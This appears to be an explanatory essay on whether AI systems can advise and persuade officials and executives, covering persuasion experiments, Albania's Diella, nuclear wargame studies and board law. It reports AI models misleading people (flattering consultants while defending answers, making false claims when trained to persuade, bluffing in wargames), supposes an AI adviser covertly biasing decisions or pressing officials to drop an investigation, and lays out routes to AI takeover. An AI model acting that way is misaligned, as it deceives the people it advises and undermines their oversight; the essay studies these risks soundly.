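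Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Companies that cut their prices sharply may be more likely to fail, but often because they were already in trouble. A system that learned this pattern could correctly predict that a company will probably fail if it cuts prices, and still be wrong to advise against the cut. The institute is studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real company.

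A forecast can also change what it predicts. Suppose an AI tells a minister that there is a 70% chance of a rail strike, and she offers the unions a better deal. If there is no strike, the forecast scores badly, although it was useful and may have been accurate when the AI made it. Judging an AI adviser only by its score would therefore reward it for warning her too late to prevent the strike.

Long-term decisions are harder still. The Cup covers only four months, and Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years. Good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly. The usual method, which starts from how often similar things happened in the past, can also fail when something new is happening. Astral Codex Ten notes that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Some decisions,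 such as whether to go to war or sell the company, are made only once. A forecaster whose 80% predictions come true 80% of the time is a good guide over hundreds of decisions, but a leader who loses everything on one decision can't make up the loss on later ones.

### Whose judgement is good?

It is hard to establish that experienced humans have strategic judgement, though people who say that AI lacks it usually assume they do. The three investors in the Kickstarter tournament had similar training, yet one did fairly well and another did no better than chance, a difference nobody could have predicted from their CVs. Csaszar and colleagues say it isn't clear who the world's best strategic evaluator is, or how anyone would find out.

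Suppose an executive makes the right choice 60% of the time in decisions where a coin would be right half the time. By the usual statistical standards, the number of decisions needed to show that she is better than the coin is about

$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}\right)^2}{0.1^2} \approx 194$$

At five major decisions a year, this would take 39 years, even if every decision had a clear and independent result. If a thousand executives with no skill each made ten such decisions, about one would get all ten right by chance, and would probably become famous.

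This weakens the sceptics' case, because a board that rejects an AI adviser for lack of a proven record may never have had such a record for its human advisers. But it doesn't show that the AI is any good. Without reliable feedback, people tend to identify good strategists by other signs, such as a senior job, influence over important people or an idea that later became popular. A capable AI could learn to produce some such signs, especially confident and well-argued advice, without making better decisions.

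## Can AI persuade experts and officials?

An adviser also has to persuade the person who makes the decision. In text conversations with members of the public, AI systems now change opinions more than champion debaters and professional fundraisers do. But no published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI can change a decision by a legislator, a civil servant or a chief executive. The evidence about officials is indirect and comes from studies of the public, of professionals who used AI for other reasons, and of human attempts to inform officials.

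### AI against champion debaters

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 paid online participants. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic, and a persuader's effect is the average change in participants' ratings minus the average change in the control group's.

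The researchers gave the human persuaders a lot of help. The debaters chose which proposals everyone would argue about, and all the expert groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 of the best from a contest of 1,154 people | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
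| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, some of it against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI (six models) | Instructions to rely on information | 13 to 14 |

The coaching tool showed the debaters how the AI had been instructed and what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then used more facts, but the improvement in their results was small enough to be due to chance. The best individual human result was 9.9 points.

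The AI won largely because it was fast. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI therefore seems to argue about as well as a champion, but it can fit about three times as many factual claims into a conversation.

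This makes the result a weaker guide to lobbying. A lobbyist can spend a week on a two-page briefing, and the official who reads it doesn't care how long it took to write. The human persuaders in the experiment couldn't paste in prepared text, or even type while waiting for a reply. Speed would still be an advantage when an official has a string of questions late at night and wants immediate answers.

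The fourth experiment measured an action, giving to charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21p more. However, the conversations took place in text rather than in person, and it is easy to give away a bonus you have just received.

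Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI and the canvassers no longer had a detectable effect on donations.

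### Training a model to persuade

Persuasion is much easier to check than leadership. Researchers can ask for someone's opinion before and after a conversation, get a result within minutes, and repeat this with thousands of people. Developers can therefore train AI systems to persuade.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had already done so in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a study of 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move, rather than which answer the person would prefer. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

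This method raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. It added only about 0.6 points to the commercial models, possibly because each model's replies were too similar for the choice between them to matter. Training models to imitate the most persuasive conversations made almost no difference. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better, raising the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Giving it personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

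The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Using the reward model to choose replies cut the share of accurate claims by about 2 percentage points in the open models. A newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. When the newer version was instructed to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. One would expect this from training on a score based only on changes of opinion, because such a score doesn't penalise false claims.

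But false claims don't seem to be why these models persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, and it made slightly more false claims without persuading people any better. In the 2026 experiments, true and false claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were very bad at noticing when their partner had made things up. So a developer could probably build an honest model that persuades nearly as well, but the people talking to it wouldn't be able to tell it from a dishonest one.

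Training an AI to persuade officials would be much harder. The score in these studies is the answer a paid stranger gives a few minutes after a conversation. An official's decision may come months later, after many other people have influenced it. As with company mergers, finding out which of two approaches is slightly better could take more than a thousand attempts with each, and few governments have that many officials deciding the same question.

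### From the public to officials

Suppose an AI talks to an energy minister about a proposed data centre, and her support rises from 45 to 58 on the 100-point scale, so that she now mildly favours it. Then her staff check the AI's figures, the finance ministry objects to the cost, and a group of residents threatens to vote against her party. A rival company sends a lobbyist she has known for ten years. She may turn the project down, even if the AI changed her opinion as much as it would have changed anyone else's.

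Nobody argued the other side in the experiments, but in politics somebody usually does, and they can use AI too. If both sides have equally good systems, their effects may largely cancel out. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the companies that build the systems would then have more influence, because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

Staff are a good defence against false claims. In the most persuasive conditions of the 2025 study, about 30% of the AI's claims were inaccurate. An aide who checked five of them at random would find at least one false claim about 83% of the time ($1 - 0.7^5$), and the minister might then stop listening to the AI. But checking facts is a much weaker defence against an AI that makes only true claims and omits those that hurt its case. A human lobbyist can do this too, but an aide can ask a lobbyist what is missing and remember the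 answer next year.

Knowledge of the subject may not protect officials much. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This is only weak evidence about experts, because the better-informed participants were still members of the public, and the figures measure the AI's lead over human persuaders rather than how far the AI moved each group.

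Changing people's opinions also doesn't necessarily change their decisions. If an AI raised every committee member's support for a proposal from 20 to 33 out of 100, the average effect would be large, but it would win no votes. If the members started at 45, the same change could win all of them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI's effects on what people thought were unrelated to its effects on what they did. Information-heavy conversations, which worked best at changing opinions, were less effective at getting people to take political action.

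### What moved Brazilian mayors

Research on human persuasion gives some idea of how persuadable officials are. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with an association of Brazilian municipalities at a convention for newly elected mayors. They invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session about sending reminder letters to taxpayers. Experiments elsewhere had shown that such letters increase the share of people who pay. Another 937 mayors received no invitation.

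Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the towns in the uninvited group were using reminders. Attending the session raised the chance by about 10 percentage points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the researchers had to work out the effect of attending from the effect of the invitation:

$$\text{effect of attending} = \frac{\text{adoption if invited} - \text{adoption if not invited}}{\text{share of invited mayors who attended}}$$

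This assumes that an invitation made no difference to mayors who stayed away. Working backwards, the invitation raised adoption by about 3.8 points, or one extra town for every 26 mayors invited. If an unsolicited message from an AI influenced the mayors who read it as much as attending influenced those who came, but only 5% read it, adoption would rise by half a point. An AI therefore has to get officials' attention before it can influence them, a step the experiments avoided by paying participants.

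The mayors were also unusually easy to persuade in this case. Reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, and they bring in money that mayors want. An organisation the mayors trusted ran the session with researchers from well-known universities. An AI asking an official to approve something expensive or dangerous would have none of these advantages. Ten points is therefore probably closer to an upper limit for one short contact than to a typical result. However, an AI that could answer each mayor's own questions might do better than a lecture.

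A decision can outlast the opinion behind it. The towns were still using the letters more than a year after the session, by which time most of the AI's effect on the British participants had faded. An official who changes her mind for a week can sign a 20-year contract, so it is less reassuring that opinions fade when AI persuades officials than when it persuades voters.

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, how much an early childhood programme would improve test scores, and then showed them the result of a real study. On average, the officials moved about a third of the way from their own estimate to the study's, though about a quarter didn't move at all. They showed no general tendency to accept only results that confirmed what they already thought. But they gave too little weight to sample size. One study's sample was nearly 11 times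 as large as another's, but the researchers roughly calculated that the officials gave it less than twice the weight.

So these officials were open to evidence but not very good at judging its strength. An AI could exploit this weakness by citing many small, favourable studies. A commentary on the research, *Do Brazilian mayors use empirical research to make policy choices?* (2021), already warned that many groups try to persuade local politicians with selective evidence and can overload them with information.

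### Experiments with legislators and executives

The closest thing to a test of AI persuasion on legislators is a 2020 experiment that measured whether they replied to emails, not whether they changed their minds. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails about issues such as gun control and taxes to roughly 7,200 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote the others. According to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, the reply rates differed by only about 2%, so legislators' offices apparently found the AI's emails almost as believable as the students'.

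Kreps and Kriner expect officials to become more sceptical of letters as AI makes them easier to produce. A constituent's letter carries weight partly because it took effort to write. If a legislator receives 5,000 excellent letters and suspects that one program wrote them all, she may ignore them and commission a poll. Better AI writing could therefore make letters less effective at persuading officials.

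More recent studies have looked at business people, but none used an AI with a goal of its own. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chip company Nvidia. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and less accurate, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate. One share price is a poor test of accuracy, because a rally would have made the optimistic forecasts more accurate. But the study does show that a chatbot can change what executives think without being told to.

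A model can also defend a bad answer when a professional questions it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 BCG consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they challenged its answer, it produced more statistics in support. When they kept pushing, it apologised and flattered them but kept its conclusion. The study recorded what the model wrote, so it doesn't show that the consultants gave in. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may behave better. Still, a minister who checks an AI's advice by asking it whether it is sure may become more confident in the advice without good reason.

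### Is there a ceiling?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI won't do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The 2026 experiments suggest that trained humans are not near the limit of persuasion in general, because AI beat every group of them by at least 4 points. But those humans worked alone, by text and without software. The prediction about self-interest remains largely untested, because participants lost nothing by changing an opinion about a policy and very little by giving away part of a £1 bonus.

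Some evidence suggests a limit to how much more persuasive AI can become in a single conversation. In the 2026 experiments, the effect rose with the logarithm of the number of factual claims, so each additional claim added less than the one before. The AI made about 12 claims per conversation when slowed down and about 37 at full speed, and the effect was 4.2 points larger at full speed. If the pattern continued, adding another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims. The AI already wrote roughly 2,000 words in a typical conversation, and three times as many would take about 25 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, not counting the participant's replies.

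This estimate assumes that future models will also win by supplying more information. A better model might instead choose the three facts that matter most to a particular person, although personal information has added little so far. Larger models may not help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training with ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 points. They also cite theories of communication in which persuasion has hard psychological limits.

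*Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports a study in which tailored messages and chatbot conversations worked no better than a single basic argument. That conflicts with the 2025 study, where conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. The 2025 study was larger and is probably the better guide to conversations like its own, in which the AI often supplied many facts. If the smaller effect is typical elsewhere, an AI lobbyist would be little more persuasive than a good leaflet.

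### Many people, or one person many times

AI can have a large effect on a country even if it can shift each person's views only slightly. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of an average political advertisement. Similar tests in Canada and Poland found larger effects. About one in ten voters there said they had switched to the candidate the AI supported, compared with one in 25 in the United States, according to The Spokesman-Review. Officials may follow voters whom an AI has persuaded, even if they ignore its arguments themselves.

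*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 by traditional methods. Persuading 10,000 voters would therefore cost $480,000 to $750,000 instead of $1 million. That is a useful saving for a campaign, but traditional methods still reach large numbers of people more easily, because few voters want a long political discussion with a chatbot.

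Officials who already consult an AI adviser bring it their questions, so it can repeat an argument before the effect of the last conversation fades. Hackenburg and colleagues don't settle whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. People may learn an adviser's habits and discount its advice accordingly, as they do with a colleague who always wants more money for his department. Other people could also try to persuade the adviser, as customers did with the AI running Anthropic's office shop.

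Even if the effects don't add up, the number of decisions matters. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an AI adviser has a 2% chance of changing any one decision, and that a ministry consults it on 200 decisions a year. It would change four of them in an average year, and the chance that it would change at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 98\%$$

The danger depends on how many officials could give the AI what it needs. If it needs one particular official to drop an investigation, it has a 2% chance of success, and a clumsy attempt could get it switched off. If any of 50 officials could help, and their decisions are independent, the chance of persuading at least one rises to about 64%. But officials talk to each other, so somebody would probably notice after ten strange requests.

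A slight bias across many ordinary decisions would be much harder to notice. If the ministry normally approves half of its applications, and the AI turned 2% of all decisions from refusals into approvals, the approval rate would rise from 50% to 52%. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that change would take nearly 10,000 decisions made with the AI and as many made without it, or about 100 years' worth at 200 a year. The ministry would do better to give the same applications to several different AI systems and have its staff look closely at the cases where the systems disagree.

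## AI in government and boardrooms: what it does now and who keeps authority

Albania's AI "minister", Diella, is in practice a chatbot that helps citizens obtain official documents. A Swedish prime minister has asked chatbots for second opinions, and British civil servants have used AI to summarise, draft and sort. In all three countries people still make the decisions, and company law generally keeps AI off boards. But if officials and executives get used to accepting AI advice, they could lose much of their control even without giving an AI a formal role.

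### Albania's AI minister

The Albanian government launched Diella in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's online portal. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his cabinet in charge of public procurement, the contracts the state awards to private companies. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) quotes his promise that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption".

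The title had little legal substance. Article 100 of Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person, meaning a human being, DW reports. When journalists asked the president whether the appointment violated the constitution, he did not call the role a ministerial post, according to Courthouse News. His decree, quoted in Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister*, made Prime Minister Rama responsible for Diella's "creation and operation", so Rama has to answer for its mistakes.

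The new title didn't change what the software did either. In *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, AlgorithmWatch thought Diella would probably decide, at least in part, which bids won. But Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that it was still technically a chatbot in February 2026. An IT expert she interviewed knew of no public evidence that it made decisions by itself. In August the government still hadn't fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

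By November, the plan was for AI to analyse risks and prepare documents under a new system of centralised purchasing, and for Diella to keep a virtual file on each business so that companies don't have to resubmit the same papers, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. A second AI system, Gjoni, will also work on procurement. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports Rama as saying that companies that lose a bid will be able to check the process by hand.

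Rama still wants AI to handle procurement entirely, according to 24 Ore's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* (2026). Yet in a September speech to the United Nations, reported in Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he said that no machine has democratic legitimacy and that a human institution and a name must stand behind every decision that affects the public. These positions are compatible if AI does all the work and an official signs the result, but much would then depend on how carefully the official reads it.

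Many people use Diella as a chatbot. 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports a video message in Diella's voice that claims more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 stamped documents since the launch. These are the government's own figures, and they measure how much people use the service, not whether Diella could judge a tender.

Some questions in procurement are easy to check, such as which bid is cheapest and whether the bidder has paid its taxes. But corrupt officials can write the requirements so that only one company meets them. Suppose a tender for water pumps requires ten years' experience with a model that only one local firm has installed. Even an impartial AI would choose that firm. It could help more by searching thousands of old tenders for requirements that only one bidder met, but someone who knows about pumps would still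 have to judge whether a suspicious requirement was necessary.

An AI system can't take bribes, but it offers little protection against corruption if the people who control its instructions and data can be bribed. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The investigation was still under way in August, and Diella's own development wasn't among the suspect contracts. The case doesn't show that anyone has tampered with Diella.

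### Second opinions in Sweden, summaries in Britain

In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told a business newspaper that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat. Euronews' *Primeiro-ministro sueco usa IA para tomar decisões no governo* (2025) reports that he asked them, for example, what others had done and whether the government should be thinking the exact opposite. He said this didn't replace political decisions. His spokesman added that no security-sensitive information went to the chatbots.

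Asking for the opposite view is a fairly safe way to use an adviser, because it gives the prime minister more options and leaves him to choose. Virginia Dignum, an AI researcher at Umeå University, warned that the more people rely on AI for simple things, the greater the risk of overconfidence. Nobody outside the government can tell from one interview whether a chatbot changed any of Kristersson's decisions.

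On 26 October 2026, Sweden's Government Offices, which include the ministries and the prime minister's staff, blocked the browser versions of ChatGPT and Claude on work computers, according to Realitatea's *Țara UE care le interzice angajaților de la stat să mai folosească* (2026). The offices were worried about confidential information going to companies with which they had no contract, and the block has little to do with the quality of the chatbots' advice. Staff can still use Microsoft's Copilot, and some can use the ChatGPT and Claude models through an internal platform, according to Mediafax's *Securitatea datelor*.

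Copilot can also run Claude models. Microsoft switches them off by default in the European Union, and the Swedish government hasn't confirmed whether it has switched them on, so the public can't tell from a list of approved products which model is advising a minister. Auditors at Sweden's transport agency found staff using about ten AI services widely and in risky ways, and criticised how some staff handled both the AI's output and the information they entered.

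Britain has published more evaluations than most countries. In late 2024, about 20,000 civil servants tried Copilot for three months and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. But people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence in its own trial that time savings had raised productivity. When its evaluators watched people work, those with Copilot summarised reports faster and better, but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. These results are for 2024 models, and newer ones would probably do much better with spreadsheets.

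A government tool called Consult groups the replies to public consultations by theme. In 2025 it sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the work. This division of labour is sensible because an expert can read a sample of the replies and see whether the AI grouped them correctly. But the evaluations did not measure whether ministers made better decisions. Even with a perfect summary, a minister would still have to choose between lower bills and new pipes.

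### Advice in a nuclear crisis

AI advice could matter most in a military crisis, when leaders have little time to check it. In the best-known early test, the 2024 study *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. All five models tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

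Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a more elaborate game. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 in total. On every turn, a model did the following:

1. It assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's credibility.
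2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do.
4. It chose what it would really do, which could be different, without seeing the opponent's choice.

The models picked from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to a full nuclear exchange. Payne gave each action a number to measure escalation, but the models saw only the descriptions. To represent accidents, the software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell when this had happened. Twelve of the 21 games had an explicit deadline.

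| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

The wins don't include games in which a model played itself. The percentages in the last row are less precise than they look, because each model played only 14 sides. GPT-5.2's 14% represents two games, and in both the accident rule turned a lesser choice into all-out war. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

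Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behavior sharply. It used tactical nuclear weapons for only one of the six sides it played without a deadline, but for all eight it played with one. A difference this large would very rarely arise by chance, but the games with deadlines also had different stories, about matters such as the survival of a regime. As Payne acknowledges, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story.

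The models made no concessions in about 650 decisions, even when they were losing, which is the most worrying result for an adviser. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a minimal one to surrender. The mildest action the models took was returning to the starting position, which they did 45 times. Decisions in the same game aren't independent, so a cautious analyst would count the 42 sides instead. With no concessions in 42 trials, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit at about $3/42$, so these models would probably concede in fewer than 7% of such games.

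Real leaders do make concessions. In 1962, John F. Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. An AI adviser with the same tendencies as these models might never have suggested that concession. A president could explicitly ask for such options, but only if she noticed they were missing.

The models were often good at assessing each other's intentions, but didn't always act on their assessments. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike. It still predicted only a threat, and lost when GPT-5.2 attacked. Similarly, the agents that asked for reviews of their research papers then ignored the criticism.

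There are good reasons to doubt that AI would behave this way in a real crisis. Every game had a winner, which makes a concession look like a step towards losing. Payne also gave the countries characters, including one with a risk-taking leader, so the role may explain some of the aggression. He describes the models' deception as spontaneous, but the game required a public announcement and a separate private action, which encourages bluffing. The models also had reason to treat the crisis as fiction.

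Payne had no human players to compare the models with. He cites an earlier study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues found language models significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That makes it less likely that human players would have behaved as Payne's models did, although the models in the earlier study are even older.

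Payne also had the models play leaders rather than advisers. A model that has to win a game may escalate, while the same model might list the dangers if a worried official asked for advice. The simulations are therefore good evidence against giving models like these command of anything, but weaker evidence about the advice they would give. They are weaker still as evidence about today's best models, which Payne didn't test.

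### Who may sit on a board

Law in the main business jurisdictions keeps AI from holding formal authority in a company, though the rules differ in detail.

| Jurisdiction | Who may be a director |
|---|---|
| Delaware, home of many large American companies | Only natural persons |
| United Kingdom | At least one director must be a natural person, and another company may be a director too |
| Germany | Only natural persons with full legal capacity may sit on a public company's management board |

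The British rule seems to let an AI run the company that takes the second seat, though that company would need a human director of its own. Parliament passed a law in 2015 to ban companies from serving as directors in most cases, but ministers had not brought it into force ten years later.

A few organisations have given AI a nominal board seat. In 2024 the Abu Dhabi conglomerate IHC made an AI system a board observer without a vote. In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund announced that an AI called SKAI would vote on its board. One vote among several gives it little power. As with Diella, it would be more useful to know how often the human members disagree with the system and whose view prevails when they do.

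Shareholders can sue a director who breaks her duties, a court can ban her from running companies, and in serious cases she can go to prison. These penalties don't work on an AI, which has no money to lose and can be replaced by its developer with a new version the next day. Boards, insurers and courts therefore want a person to be accountable for each decision, and Rama makes the same argument about government.

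Liability gives directors a reason to check an AI's advice, but it could also encourage them to follow it. Suppose an AI recommends against buying a competitor, the board buys it anyway, and the purchase fails. The shareholders' lawyers will quote the AI's warning in court. If the board instead follows the AI and misses a good deal, it can say it took the best advice available, and probably nobody will sue. A cautious director may conclude that agreeing with the AI is safer for her, even when she thinks it is wrong.

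Existing law only partly covers directors who rely on AI. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on experts they have chosen carefully, but the rule refers to persons, so it's unclear whether it covers advice that comes directly from an AI. British law requires directors to use independent judgement. It also recognises shadow directors, people whose instructions the board is accustomed to following, and they can owe duties to the company. If a board routinely followed an AI's instructions, the AI couldn't be a shadow director because it isn't a person. Its developer might be one, but the law exempts professional advice, and the developer would surely argue that it provided only advice.

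Most companies are far from this point. In a 2025 McKinsey survey, 23% of respondents said their organisations were expanding the use of AI agents in at least one part of the business. For any single function, such as IT or marketing, the figure was at most 10%. The numbers have probably risen since. But an agent that resets passwords counts the same in such surveys as one that recommends a merger, so they are weak evidence of who makes the important decisions.

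### Control without an appointment

Even Narayanan, who expects AI to spread slowly, has discussed a future in which chief executives leave many of their biggest decisions to AI. They would keep their jobs and legal authority, but they might no longer be running their companies. Leaving these decisions to AI wouldn't require one system with general intelligence, because an executive might rely on separate systems for prices, hiring and acquisitions.

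How often a leader accepts AI advice is a poor measure of who is in control. Suppose an AI makes 200 recommendations to a minister in a year, 20 of them bad, and she rejects 10. If she understands the subjects well, all 10 may be bad, and the other 10 bad ones get through. If she rejects recommendations more or less at random, she will stop only about one of the bad ones and let about 19 through, though she may believe she is supervising the AI. She accepts 95% of the advice in both cases.

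Competition could push ministers and managers who check an AI's advice to approve it without checking. Checking takes time, and if the AI is usually right, most of that time seems wasted. A company whose managers approve everything at once will move faster than a rival whose managers read the analysis. After a few years, the managers who approve everything may also be worse at spotting bad plans, because they no longer do the work that taught their predecessors how.

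Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over governments and companies without any AI planning a takeover. In their account, these institutions serve ordinary people partly because states need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI does the work, organisations can give less weight to what people want, and those that still keep people in the process are at a competitive disadvantage. Losing influence in one area then weakens people's position in others. For instance, rich companies with few employees could lobby for laws that suit them, and voters who no longer pay much of the tax would have less power to object.

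Oil-rich countries offer a rough comparison. A government that lives on oil money depends less on its citizens' work and taxes, and many such governments have treated their citizens badly. Norway avoided this, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. This suggests countries should settle who controls AI before they depend on it, though we can't predict from a few oil states how a world of AI-run companies would behave.

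Critics argue that taking advice isn't the same as losing control, since a patient who always follows a good doctor's advice still gets the good health she wants. If AI advisers really pursue their users' goals, they could warn people that they are losing influence and help them organise. On this view, the danger comes from advisers with the wrong goals, and the solution is to build better ones. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that an adviser can serve its own user faithfully and still leave everyone worse off. Each company's AI may correctly advise it to replace its staff, but few owners would want to live in a country where every company had done so.

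Narayanan and Kapoor would add that organisations have strong reasons to keep control, because they bear the consequences of an AI's mistakes, and that slow adoption gives them time to learn how to keep it. They expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. Their argument is convincing where mistakes show up quickly, as in a warehouse, but less so for strategy and policy. Leaders are most likely to remain able to supervise AI in the areas where it already does well.

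There is little sign so far that governments are handing authority to AI. Albania's AI has had a title but little power, Swedish officials can use only approved tools, and British experts check the AI's sorting. But gradual deference would look much like this in its early years, and none of these governments publishes how often officials overrule an AI's advice. Without that record, an outsider couldn't tell whether officials are using AI well or accepting its advice without thinking.

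### Does a catastrophe require leadership skills?

A takeover in which AI wins over officials and runs organisations depends on the skills needed to lead companies and advise governments. Other ways AI could cause a disaster depend on those skills much less.

| Route | What the AI must do well | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Attack by technical means | Find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems | Leave the systems exposed |
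| Seizure of power by a small group | Technical and routine work, on orders | Strategy, contacts and legal authority |
| Gradual deference | Give advice that people find convincing | Accept it without checking |
| Political takeover by the AI itself | Lead, negotiate and plan for years | Obey, or fail to notice |

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without needing to persuade a board or a minister. Although the incident wasn't a catastrophe, it shows that AI agents can seriously harm an outside organisation using only the kind of skill that training on checkable tasks improves most. The same skill could do far more damage if used against a power grid or a hospital network.

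Sceptics can reply that doing damage is much easier than holding power. An AI that disabled a country's electricity grid would also cut off its own computers, and people would have reason to refuse to work for it. Weak leadership skills are therefore an obstacle to a lasting takeover, but they would not stop an AI from causing mass harm with no plan for what comes next.

The obstacle may also be smaller than it sounds, because people will work for an employer they don't find inspiring. The agent that ran the San Francisco shop hired people despite being a poor strategist. An AI with stolen money could hire contractors who never learned whom they were working for. It would have more trouble with tasks that need loyalty under pressure, such as keeping a crew working after the police had told them to stop.

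Human leaders can supply the abilities an AI lacks. A general planning a coup already has a strategy, allies and the right to give orders, but he has always needed thousands of soldiers and clerks to carry out those orders, and coups have failed because enough of these people refused. Tom Davidson and colleagues argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by doing their work. The AI would need to be competent and obedient, but its own political judgement would hardly matter.

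## Experiments that could settle the question

An AI developer could find out within months whether training a model on mathematics and code makes it a better manager. Testing whether AI can run real companies would take more than a thousand firms and about two years, and testing its policy advice could take longer. Skyfall AI, a start-up that buys small businesses for its AI to run, reports that one of these businesses more than doubled its monthly revenue, but a single company's revenue can grow that much by luck.

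### Training a model without teaching it management

To measure transfer, a developer would make three copies of one model. It would train the first only on tasks a program can check, such as proofs and code, and the second on simulated companies and negotiations. The third would get no further training. All three would then run simulated companies with rules none of them had seen, and try to persuade volunteers. The transfer ratio would be the first copy's gain over the third, divided by the second copy's gain over the third. The developer would repeat the experiment with models of several sizes.

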